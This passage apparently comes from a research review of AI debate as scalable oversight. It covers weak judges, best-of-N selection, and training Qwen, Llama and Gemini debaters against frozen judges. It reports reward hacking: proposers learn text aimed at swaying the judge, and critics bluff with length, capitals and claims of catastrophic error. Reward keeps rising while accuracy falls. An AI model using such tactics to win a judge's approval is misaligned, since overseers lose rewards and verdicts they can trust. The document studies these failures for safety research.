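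A critic can also help a judge by agreeing with a correct answer. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it often inferred a wrong rule for the puzzle and rejected a correct grid. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points. With the Qwen judge, adding the statement left acceptance of right answers almost unchanged and cut acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points.

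### Two conditions for debate to help

The team proposes two conditions for debate to help a weak judge. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims against the problem instead of just repeating them.

The next table compares the pairings on both conditions. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong verdicts. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an example.

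| Judge | Macro-F1, answer only | Critic's macro-F1 | Macro-F1 after debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

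In the three successful pairings, the critic performed much better than the judge, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic had no useful advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critique. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

Two programming problems show how the judges differed. In one, the program had to build a tree of n points with a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program tried to build a tree for any total of at least n. The Qwen judge at first saw only the answer, traced the program on the sample inputs, and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a new input, found that the program failed, and rejected it. In the other problem, the critic told the gpt-oss judge that the program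 failed when n = 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted it with 99 per cent confidence.

The best evidence that the critic's lead matters comes from an experiment on a single pairing. The team used the same solutions and criticisms from the larger Qwen model on the code problems, and changed only the judge or its instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example itself; the simpler ones didn't. The critic's own score was about 0.856 throughout.

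| Judge and instructions | Answer only | With critic's opening | Gain | Critic's lead over judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 18.5 points | 19.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 10.1 points | 11.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 4.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 5.7 points | 6.8 points |

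The gain was always about a point less than the critic's lead over the judge, because the judge ended up close to the critic's score however able it was on its own. A large gain from debate may therefore only mean that the judge started out poor or had poor instructions. With the larger judge and simpler instructions, full debate beat consultancy by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

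The evidence that checking matters is weaker. The checking rates come from Claude Opus, which read samples of the transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about each. The team had not yet compared Opus's answers with a person's, and one of the judges it assessed was another Claude Opus model. The gpt-oss critic was also worse than its judge, so a judge that mostly ignored it lost no accuracy on average. Separating the two conditions would require pairing a much better critic with a judge that doesn't check.

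Elasky and colleagues' later account casts more doubt on the role of checking. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly the share of answers it classified correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But the team now thinks the judge was probably mostly adopting the critic's view, even though it was told to check for itself and seemed to do so.

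If so, a developer could drop the judge and label the answers about as accurately with the critic's verdict alone. The reader who questioned macro-F1 similarly complained that this set-up was closer to a grader with extra support than to an adversarial debate. The critic here had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. In a zero-sum debate, the critic wins whenever the proposer's answer is rejected, even if the answer is right, so a judge that copies the critic would be useless.

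### One criticism was enough

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of debate's benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but accuracy barely changed. Leaving out the later speeches cut the cost of a Claude Opus debate from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle.

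Adding a second advocate did not help the judge as much as adding a critic. The team gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution to the same programming problem. This made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, however, hearing two consultants closed most of the gap with debate. Those consultants argued for opposing answers, so the judge always heard a case against the wrong one.

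These results apply to models that researchers prompted, but did not train, to debate. Such models may make poor use of a second turn, and training could improve this. A judge that sees only the opening criticism also misses any reply from the proposer showing that the criticism is false. On the programming problems, the critics wrongly objected to a correct program in 3 to 11 per cent of all cases, often after tracing the code incorrectly.

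### How much five pairings can show

The team describes its explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. Even a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten by chance. The team also considered other measures that failed to separate the pairings, which makes a chance match more likely. Both puzzle pairings succeeded and two of the three code pairings failed, so the type of task may matter too. In every pairing, the critic and the judge came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots that a judge from another family would lack.

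Debate may still have had a small effect in the two failures, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of more than about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. The team recommends measuring the critic's lead on a small set of problems with known answers before using debate to supply rewards, which is sensible where such answers exist.

The official answers used to score judges can be wrong. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in which their strongest judge had picked the answer marked wrong. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater defending that answer had found a reading that supported it. The 2026 team dropped a popular programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, after finding possible faults in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task required a series of dates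 including both the first and last day, but its test checked for one date fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions, and the judge's correct decision to accept their programs was counted as an error.

### Widening the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how the outcome of a debate depends on the gap between judge and debaters. They had 13 models act as both judges and debaters in every combination, using 20 questions from each of four datasets. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer. They also gave each model one rating for judging (J) and another for its success as a debater in making judges choose wrongly (D). These ratings work like those in chess:

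Chance that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right half the time, and one rated 400 points higher is right 91 per cent of the time.

On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges, probably because a more capable model also argues the honest side better. On the fourth dataset, BoolQ, capability made little difference to either skill. For these models, then, accuracy depended mainly on the judge's ability and fell little when the debaters were stronger.

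That seems to conflict with the Qwen experiment, in which a larger judge was no more accurate once it had read the critic's opening. The difference is probably due to the debate formats. The Qwen critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the judge could adopt the critic's verdict. Engels and colleagues assigned their debaters opposite answers, so the judge had to decide for itself which of two equally capable models was right.

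They also estimated how often a trusted model would successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher in general ability, if necessary through intermediate models that each oversee the next. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. A debate judge that guesses is right half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing. Debate's estimate is much higher than the others only because random play almost never wins those games. The 51.7 per cent figure is also an extrapolation, since the most and least capable models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

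### Panels of weak judges

Panels add little when their members share errors. *SLMJury* tested all ten three-model panels that could be formed from its five best judges, and they scored between 88.82 and 89.61 per cent, close to the best single judge's 89.55. Groups of judges that discussed their verdicts were less accurate than their strongest member alone. The scores were high partly because the task was easier than judging a debate, since each judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a student model's solution matched it.

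### Untrained debaters and unlike mistakes

None of these researchers trained the debaters against the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters' earlier training had encouraged honesty, which may have weakened the side defending a wrong answer. The 2026 critics received no reward or penalty based on the judge's verdict. Training against the judge would reward the proposer for giving the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts, and even after a debate the three best judges accepted at least a fifth of the wrong answers. Judges may therefore be much less accurate on debaters trained against them than on the debaters in these studies.

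A weaker model may also make different mistakes from a person. Elasky and colleagues found that the judges in their unsuccessful pairings made elementary arithmetic errors when they did try to check a claim. A person could use a calculator, or run the disputed program with n = 0, but few people would read hundreds of long technical debates with equal care.

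## What happens when debaters are trained against a fixed judge

In the training experiments below, the judge never changes, so the debaters can keep searching for its errors for as long as training lasts.

### Best-of-N as a cheap test

Reinforcement learning on debates takes a lot of compute, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to debate, such as a badly chosen learning rate. Best-of-N approximates it with less compute. A model writes N outputs, and the researcher keeps the one the judge scores highest. If selecting outputs this way lowers accuracy, training against that judge may well lower it too.

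In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment extended this method to both sides of a debate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether the solution was correct, answering "yes" or "no". The score for a debate was the probability the judge gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For each question, the longer version took more than 52,000 calls to Claude and cost about $500.

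The procedure works backwards from the end of the debate. It first favours the critiques that most reduce a solution's score, then uses the reduced scores to choose among solutions. The researchers can vary N without generating anything new. In a pool of K solutions, best-of-N picks the one ranked r from the bottom with probability

(r/K)^N − ((r − 1)/K)^N

The first term is the chance that none of N random draws ranks above r, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below r. With K = 50 and N = 10, the solution picked has an 18 per cent chance of being the judge's top-ranked one and an 89 per cent chance of being in its top ten.

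Suppose the judge gives these scores to two solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | No critique | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without a critic, the judge ranks the wrong solution above the right one. An average critique is enough to reverse that order. The strongest critique doubles the right solution's lead but doesn't change accuracy, because the right solution was already ahead.

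Arcadia found something similar on 28 difficult questions. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect and also improved accuracy on formal proofs. On visual puzzles, choosing by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Optimising the critic made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

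A rebuttal helped on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. To check whether debate helped only because it used more text, the team let a lone proposer think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better than the lone proposer on programming and puzzles but worse on proofs.

Optimising the critic had a small average effect partly because the effect varied between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critiques helped because they contained an input on which the program failed. On another question, no critique contained such an input, and choosing the most damaging critique lowered accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest one added little except in programming debates with a rebuttal. The estimates get noisier as selection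 becomes stronger, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

Best-of-N can only select among outputs the model already produces. It also selects separately for each question, whereas in training the model can learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others. A good result with best-of-N is therefore encouraging, but it can't show that longer training would be safe.

### A judge that got worse while the proposer improved

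Kenton and colleagues (2026) discuss a concurrent experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to play both sides of debates about competition mathematics. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In the longer of two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic replied last. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer alone against the same judge and another with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

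The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. Both kinds of debate gave better results than the lone proposer but worse than RLVR. After the first 50 steps of training on the longer debates, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to criticise every solution harshly, and the judge was easily swayed. The proposer still kept improving at maths.

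This result comes from a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods could change in a repeat. The researchers also put more effort into the debate prompts than the lone proposer's prompts. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, it was almost always right from the start, and the methods were hard to tell apart. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited each piece of reasoning to 768 tokens.

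The experiment does show that model verdicts are much cheaper than human ones. A run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost about $250. Human verdicts alone would cost roughly a thousand times as much for a run of that size.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong incentives

A verdict is wrong if it does not match the ground truth. An incentive is wrong if a false answer earns at least as much as a true one. The proposer learns from differences in reward, so a judge can give many wrong verdicts and still provide the right incentive. The following figures are invented, but they show the same pattern as the Llama judge:

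| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge accepts a right answer | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gap between the two | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge accuracy if half the answers are right | 70% | 60% |
| Judge accuracy if 80 per cent are right | 82% | 42% |

If 80 per cent of answers are right, the judge is less accurate than a coin toss after the debaters are trained. The proposer still gains by being right, because a right answer is now three times as likely to win as a wrong one, up from less than twice as likely before training.

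Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how this gap affects learning. They studied a common type of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Let G be the gap, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, p the share of answers that are wrong, and η the learning rate. In their simplified model, p changes over time t as follows:

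dp/dt = −η × (G/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

If G is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If G is zero, training doesn't push the model in either direction, and if G is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues saw the same three outcomes when they trained a small model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards.

With half the answers right, σ in the invented example falls from 0.46 to 0.40, and G/σ falls from 0.87 to 0.50. Learning continues in the right direction, but at about 57 per cent of its earlier speed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives a practical example using unit tests, which automatically check a program's output. Peak reward was almost the same when half the correct programs were wrongly rejected (0.896) as when 5 per cent were (0.892). In both cases, 5 per cent of incorrect programs passed. These figures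 also come from a single seed.

A critic can still win so often that the proposer loses its incentive to give right answers. Suppose the judge accepts 2 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones. The judge favours right answers, but if half the answers are right, about 89 per cent of groups of eight will contain no accepted answer. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing from it. In the worked game, the blanket attack that lowered every score to 0.1 had the same effect.

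### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Rad and colleagues assume that the judge's errors are random, so the proposer has no pattern to exploit. Training can make systematic errors more common, as it did with the styled answer in the worked game.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems, using an exact checker in which they had planted errors. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Wrong acceptances did more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. For some words, accuracy stopped improving too early, and for others it collapsed, even when the checker had made few errors at the start.

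The difference depended on how each word affected the rest of the answer. One word fitted easily into otherwise sound working. Another led the model to answer in a way that caused arithmetic errors, and training then reinforced that way of answering along with the word. Nobody could have predicted which would happen from the checker's initial error rate.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that how often an automatic checker errs matters less than whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. It also warns that a checker's errors shift as the model improves, so its accuracy before training does little to predict how reliable it will remain. The evidence is fairly narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

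This helps explain why a critic's judge hacking may do less harm than a proposer's. A critic that deceives the judge causes wrong rejections, which lower the rewards for right and wrong answers alike, whereas a proposer that does so causes wrong acceptances, which directly reward it for false answers. The Llama judge's errors were mostly wrong rejections, and the proposer kept improving. A lone proposer has no critic to cause wrong rejections, so it can gain only from wrong acceptances.

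### Training Gemini debaters against a weaker judge

The fullest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, in which they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of them on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

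Averaging the judge's eight votes reduced random errors but not systematic ones. If the judge is equally likely to accept or reject a solution, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single vote and about 0.18 for the average of eight.

To detect judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the ground truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

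TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong.

Here is how the measure would respond if a proposer learned to deceive the judge, using 100 imaginary answers of which 70 are right:

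| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 67 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The proposer is no more accurate than before, although its reward alone would suggest that it had improved. The judge's MCC falls by more than half, but its accuracy falls only modestly because most answers are right and the judge still accepts them.

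MCC is also closely related to the incentive. For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals G/σ times √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of answers that are right, so it is positive whenever right answers win more often than wrong ones.

However, a judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can mislead when it is calculated across questions of differing difficulty. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of answers to easy questions and 20 per cent of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are right. The proposer gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right and 10 per cent of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge accepts 74 per cent of all right answers and 26 per cent of all wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.48. Yet on any given question, the judge is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, so the proposer earns no extra reward for being right. A developer would need to compare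 the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers on each question separately to notice this.

### The peak and what followed it

These were the highest accuracies on problems that the team had held back from training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, lone proposer | 72.6% |
| Judge, debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate led the lone proposer by 2.11 percentage points and RLVR led it by 4.67. Debate therefore closed 45 per cent (2.11/4.67) of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

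That percentage is quite uncertain because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were one point lower, the figure would be 24 per cent, and if it were one point higher, it would be 67 per cent. The team combined three runs of the lone proposer and four of debate but ran RLVR only once. It estimated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak was higher than the lone proposer's, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

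The more important difference came after the peak. The lone proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell, whereas accuracy in debate levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and then held steady. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the lone proposer's solutions contained one particular kind of text aimed at influencing the verdict. The judge's written assessments of the proposer's work shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

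A developer with an answer key could stop training the lone proposer when its accuracy peaks. Without an answer key, the developer would see only the rising reward and might train well past that point. A method that stays near its best accuracy is much safer in this situation, even if its peak is only 2 points higher.

Judge hacking also spread easily to new problems. Under RLVR, rewards were much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller with the model judge. When the team trained on only a fifth of the data, the lone proposer started hacking the judge sooner. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every problem, whereas the maths needed varies. If so, a proposer could learn a trick on a few vulnerable problems that works on all the rest, and best-of-N can't detect this kind of learning.

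The reward overrode the debaters' instructions. A proposer told to give wrong answers persuasively started with much lower accuracy, but it learned to disregard the instruction and reached a similar peak. A critic told to confirm correct solutions became just as adversarial as one told to argue against them. These are mild tests, since a model that acquired a harmful habit in training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

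### A weaker judge and an extra round

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It could now hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate. The lone proposer hacked this judge soonest. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer kept them closer still. Accuracy was also lowest with the lone proposer and highest with both the critic and the rebuttal.

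A proposer trained against the weakened judge with the rebuttal was nearly as accurate as one trained against the normal judge with a single critique. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, so an extra round seems to help most when the judge can't work out the answer alone. Later speeches added little in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but those debaters weren't trained, and the judges could check much of the work themselves.

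MCC started lower with the weakened judge and the rebuttal than with the normal judge and a single critique, but it fell at about the same rate during training. The team suspects that the rate of decline matters more for lasting accuracy than the starting level does. If so, a developer who chose between judges by testing them before training could easily choose the wrong one.

The extra round did not make the debaters more honest. The critic often bluffed, and the proposer responded with accusations and emphatic formatting in its rebuttal. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had after a single critique. The debate apparently gave it enough useful material to outweigh these tactics, although the team does not know exactly why the verdicts improved.

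### Keeping the critic under control

The main debates worked only with a limit on critique length. In preliminary experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report in their shorter account of the work that accuracy then collapsed.

If the critic wins almost every time, the proposer gains little by being right. That would explain why accuracy stopped rising, but not why it collapsed. The proposer's few wins may have depended on small differences in style. The critic's training may also have interfered with the proposer's, since one model played both roles. The published results are not enough to confirm these explanations.

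Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all gave similar accuracy, so success did not depend on a precise limit. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Even so, the team believes that training with debate leads to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the proposer's first answer when they use the trained system. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. The critics only partly fit that comparison, because they raised real objections but also tried to pressure the judge with capital letters and claims of catastrophic error.

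A word limit removes some of this pressure, but it also leaves less room for explanation. A critic may need more than 150 words to show why a subtle step fails, especially to a judge that could not have found the error itself. The limit could therefore leave mistakes undetected when only a long argument would expose them. Such mistakes are probably more common in the difficult work where people would most want to use debate.

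### Convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, so the team tested whether the critic or the judge was limiting the reward. They kept the solutions fixed and trained the critic with the correct answers in two ways. One method rewarded the critic for classifying each solution as right or wrong. The other rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions and attacking wrong ones.

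The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but learned to convince the judge only slowly. The two rewards are not directly comparable, and the team did not study these transcripts in detail. Still, the result suggests that the critic often classified a solution correctly but failed to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

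Debate with a fixed judge has a serious limitation, because making the debaters more capable helps only if the judge can use what they know. In the ordinary game, the critic can also earn reward more easily by attacking every solution and learning which attacks the judge believes.

### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia's results suggest that an untrained critic is good enough. But in preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with frozen critics did no better than a lone proposer, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

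Both findings may be right. Best-of-10 applies little pressure, and a fixed critic can handle the solutions a model already produces. During a long training run, the proposer can learn what the fixed critic misses, just as it learns what the judge misses. The critic then has to adapt to remain useful. Arcadia suggests that critic optimisation might matter only once the proposer starts to exploit the untrained critic.

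*RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) also found that critics that learn during training worked better than fixed ones for writing factual text and computer programs. But its game depends on checking the critic's claims, so the critic had less to gain from bluffing a judge. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that training settled into uninformative strategies in a more complicated form of debate, but its debaters had only one billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger models.

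Training the critic takes more computing power than keeping it fixed, and the choice also affects accuracy. A developer with a fixed critic could use the saved computing power to generate several critiques of each solution and average the judge's scores, which helped in Arcadia's follow-up. Nobody has yet compared this approach with a trained critic over a full run of reinforcement learning on the same problems.

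### How far to trust the benefit

The Gemini experiment is good evidence that an opponent can delay judge hacking. Giving the judge or the proposer a more demanding task did not work as well. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the proposer hacked it faster than before. Making the proposer set out its work in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a steeper decline.

Part of the delay may come from slower training. The team reduced the learning rate to a quarter of the lone proposer's to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. By any given step, the debating proposer therefore had less opportunity to learn anything, including how to deceive the judge. A lone proposer trained equally slowly would be a fairer comparison.

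Slower training is unlikely to explain everything. The team played proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other and found that both had largely stopped improving before the halfway point, yet accuracy remained stable afterwards. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal to the debate improved results further. But debaters trained for longer might have found a weakness that these missed.

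The team also chose the restrictions on the critic by hand, on a task where it could measure accuracy. It kept the correct answers out of the debate rewards but could still see which set-ups led to a collapse. A developer working on open-ended research or business advice could not measure accuracy this way. They could still spot some warning signs, such as a critic that wins almost every debate, but would find it much harder to notice that a word limit was letting subtle errors through.

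Mathematics is also unusual in that each problem has a definite final answer, which an honest debater can point to. The team expects persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on subjective questions. But the task may have been unusually hard for the judge in one respect. The judge was told to assess only the final answer, so when the critic exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was right.

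All the judges in these experiments were prompted models. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, but they did not track a proposer's own answers through training, as these experiments did. A person might reject an attack that persuaded Llama, or accept an argument that Gemini would reject. Carro and colleagues, who found that people and model judges respond differently to debate, warn against relying on fully automated training where the stakes are high. The word limit, for example, countered one model's preference for length. A judge trained on human verdicts might need a different limit or have a different weakness.

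## Retraining the judge and auditing it with human verdicts

A developer can repair a judge's weaknesses as the debaters find them by updating the judge on the debates that the current debaters produce. This is on-policy judge training, and it runs in a cycle:

1. The debaters train, or search for their best moves, against the current judge.
2. The developer takes a sample of the new debates and labels each with a winner.
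3. The developer updates the judge to predict those labels.
4. The debaters face the updated judge, and the cycle begins again.

In the worked game, training filled the debates with a styled false answer that the model scored at 0.8 and people at 0.2. If people label those debates, the updated judge's score for the style falls to about 0.2. The honest answer is still worth 0.7, so the proposer returns to it. If the judge also learns that length is not evidence, retraining might replace some restrictions developers now set by hand, such as word limits on critics.

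The next batch of debates will then contain hardly any styled answers. A judge that trains only on the newest debates may forget what was wrong with those answers, and the style can come back. The obvious remedy is to keep some old debates in the training data. Debaters trained against each other can also return to old strategies that their opponents have forgotten how to beat. A 2026 research plan, *my personal research agenda version 1*, describes small neural networks that learned noughts and crosses by playing each other. Training was most stable when each network prepared for the strongest of its opponent's earlier versions as well as the current one. But storing many earlier versions of a large language model would be expensive.

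### The label decides what the judge learns

With the usual logarithmic penalty, the judge learns to match the share of labels that favour the proposer in each kind of debate. Suppose one kind of fluent proof persuades 70 per cent of people, but 90 per cent of these proofs contain a mistake. Training on human verdicts moves the judge's score towards 0.7, whereas training on known answers moves it towards 0.1. Further cycles of training on human verdicts only make the judge copy people's error more exactly.

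Known answers are therefore the better labels wherever they exist, but they are usually missing when people most need debate. A developer can then train the judge on questions with known answers and hope that it judges the others equally well, or collect human verdicts, which are available for any question. Twenty cycles with 500 verdicts each would need 10,000 verdicts, which would cost $45,000 and take 2,500 hours at the rates Liu and colleagues paid. If people judged every debate in even a modest training run, they would have to supply five times as many verdicts.

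### Anthropic's experiment with known answers

Radhakrishnan tried on-policy training with known answers in 2023 and described it in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The models were versions of Claude 2, now long out of date. They debated QuALITY questions with two answer choices, and only the debaters could read the story. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, because debaters in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and held back 500 for testing.

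The debaters' reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The side arguing for answer A received the logit for A minus the logit for B, which equals

log(p_A / p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the judge's probabilities for the two answers. The other side received the same number with the opposite sign. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, the rewards are 1.39 and −1.39. Raising the judge's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.70. This reward can therefore still distinguish a good speech from an excellent one when the judge is nearly certain, but it also pays debaters to push the judge to extremes.

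On some of the questions, the judge trained at the same time to predict the correct answer from the two speeches. For comparison, a "blind" judge trained on the same questions without any speeches. These were their accuracies on the 500 test questions:

| Training step | Judge that read the speeches | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

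The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge probably improved by making better use of the speeches. Each figure for that judge is an average over debaters of varying strength, so the rise does not simply reflect better debaters at later steps. The size of the rise is less certain, because a test of 500 questions has a sampling error of about 2 points.

After training, the judge's accuracy still depended heavily on whether the honest debater was the more skilful one, though less than before. When the two debaters were equally skilful, increasing the skill of both did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

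As a next step, Radhakrishnan proposed a harder test in which experimenters would train the judge on several tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task. They would know the answers to the new task but use them only to check whether the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. This would imitate the position of a developer who has run out of known answers, so success would be much stronger evidence than a gain on more questions of the same kind.

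### Limiting how hard a debater searches

Instead of repairing the judge, a developer can limit how hard the debaters search for its errors. Quantilisation does this by ranking possible outputs by score and picking one at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the best. The outputs come from a source that the developer trusts, such as the range of things a person might write. If P(a) is the probability of output a in that source, then its probability after quantilisation is at most

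P(a) / q

With q = 0.1, no output becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the average gap between the judge's scores and people's can grow at most tenfold. In the worked game, a proposer restricted to the top tenth of its usual outputs could raise the gap from 0.006 to at most 0.06, not to 0.6. Best-of-10 has the same limit, which is one reason it puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does.

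The protection weakens when a debater makes many choices. If it picks each of two speeches from the top tenth, a particular pair can become 100 times as likely. *my personal research agenda version 1* raises this problem for language models trained by reinforcement learning. These models drift slightly from human text at every token, so they may produce long answers that a person would almost never write. The trusted source can also contain bad behaviour. If the highest-scoring 1 per cent of people on a coding task cheated, choosing from the top 1 per cent selects the cheats.

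### A critic against a frozen judge of images

A set of experiments published in 2026 used quantilisation to vary the debaters' strength in a new version of the 2018 digit game. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. They used collections of digits, clothing and photographs, each with ten possible classes. They also made a version of each collection without the simplest statistical differences between the classes.

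In consultancy, the proposer named a class and chose all four cells. In debate, a critic chose two of the four cells to lower the judge's score for that class. The judge was a small neural network trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen.

At the weakest setting, the cells were random, and the proposer named the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. At the strongest setting, it found the class and cells that the judge scored highest, and in debate both sides played perfectly. The table shows how often the proposer named the right class. In the debate games shown, the sides took turns revealing one cell at a time.

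| Images | Weakest setting | Strongest setting, consultancy | Strongest setting, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
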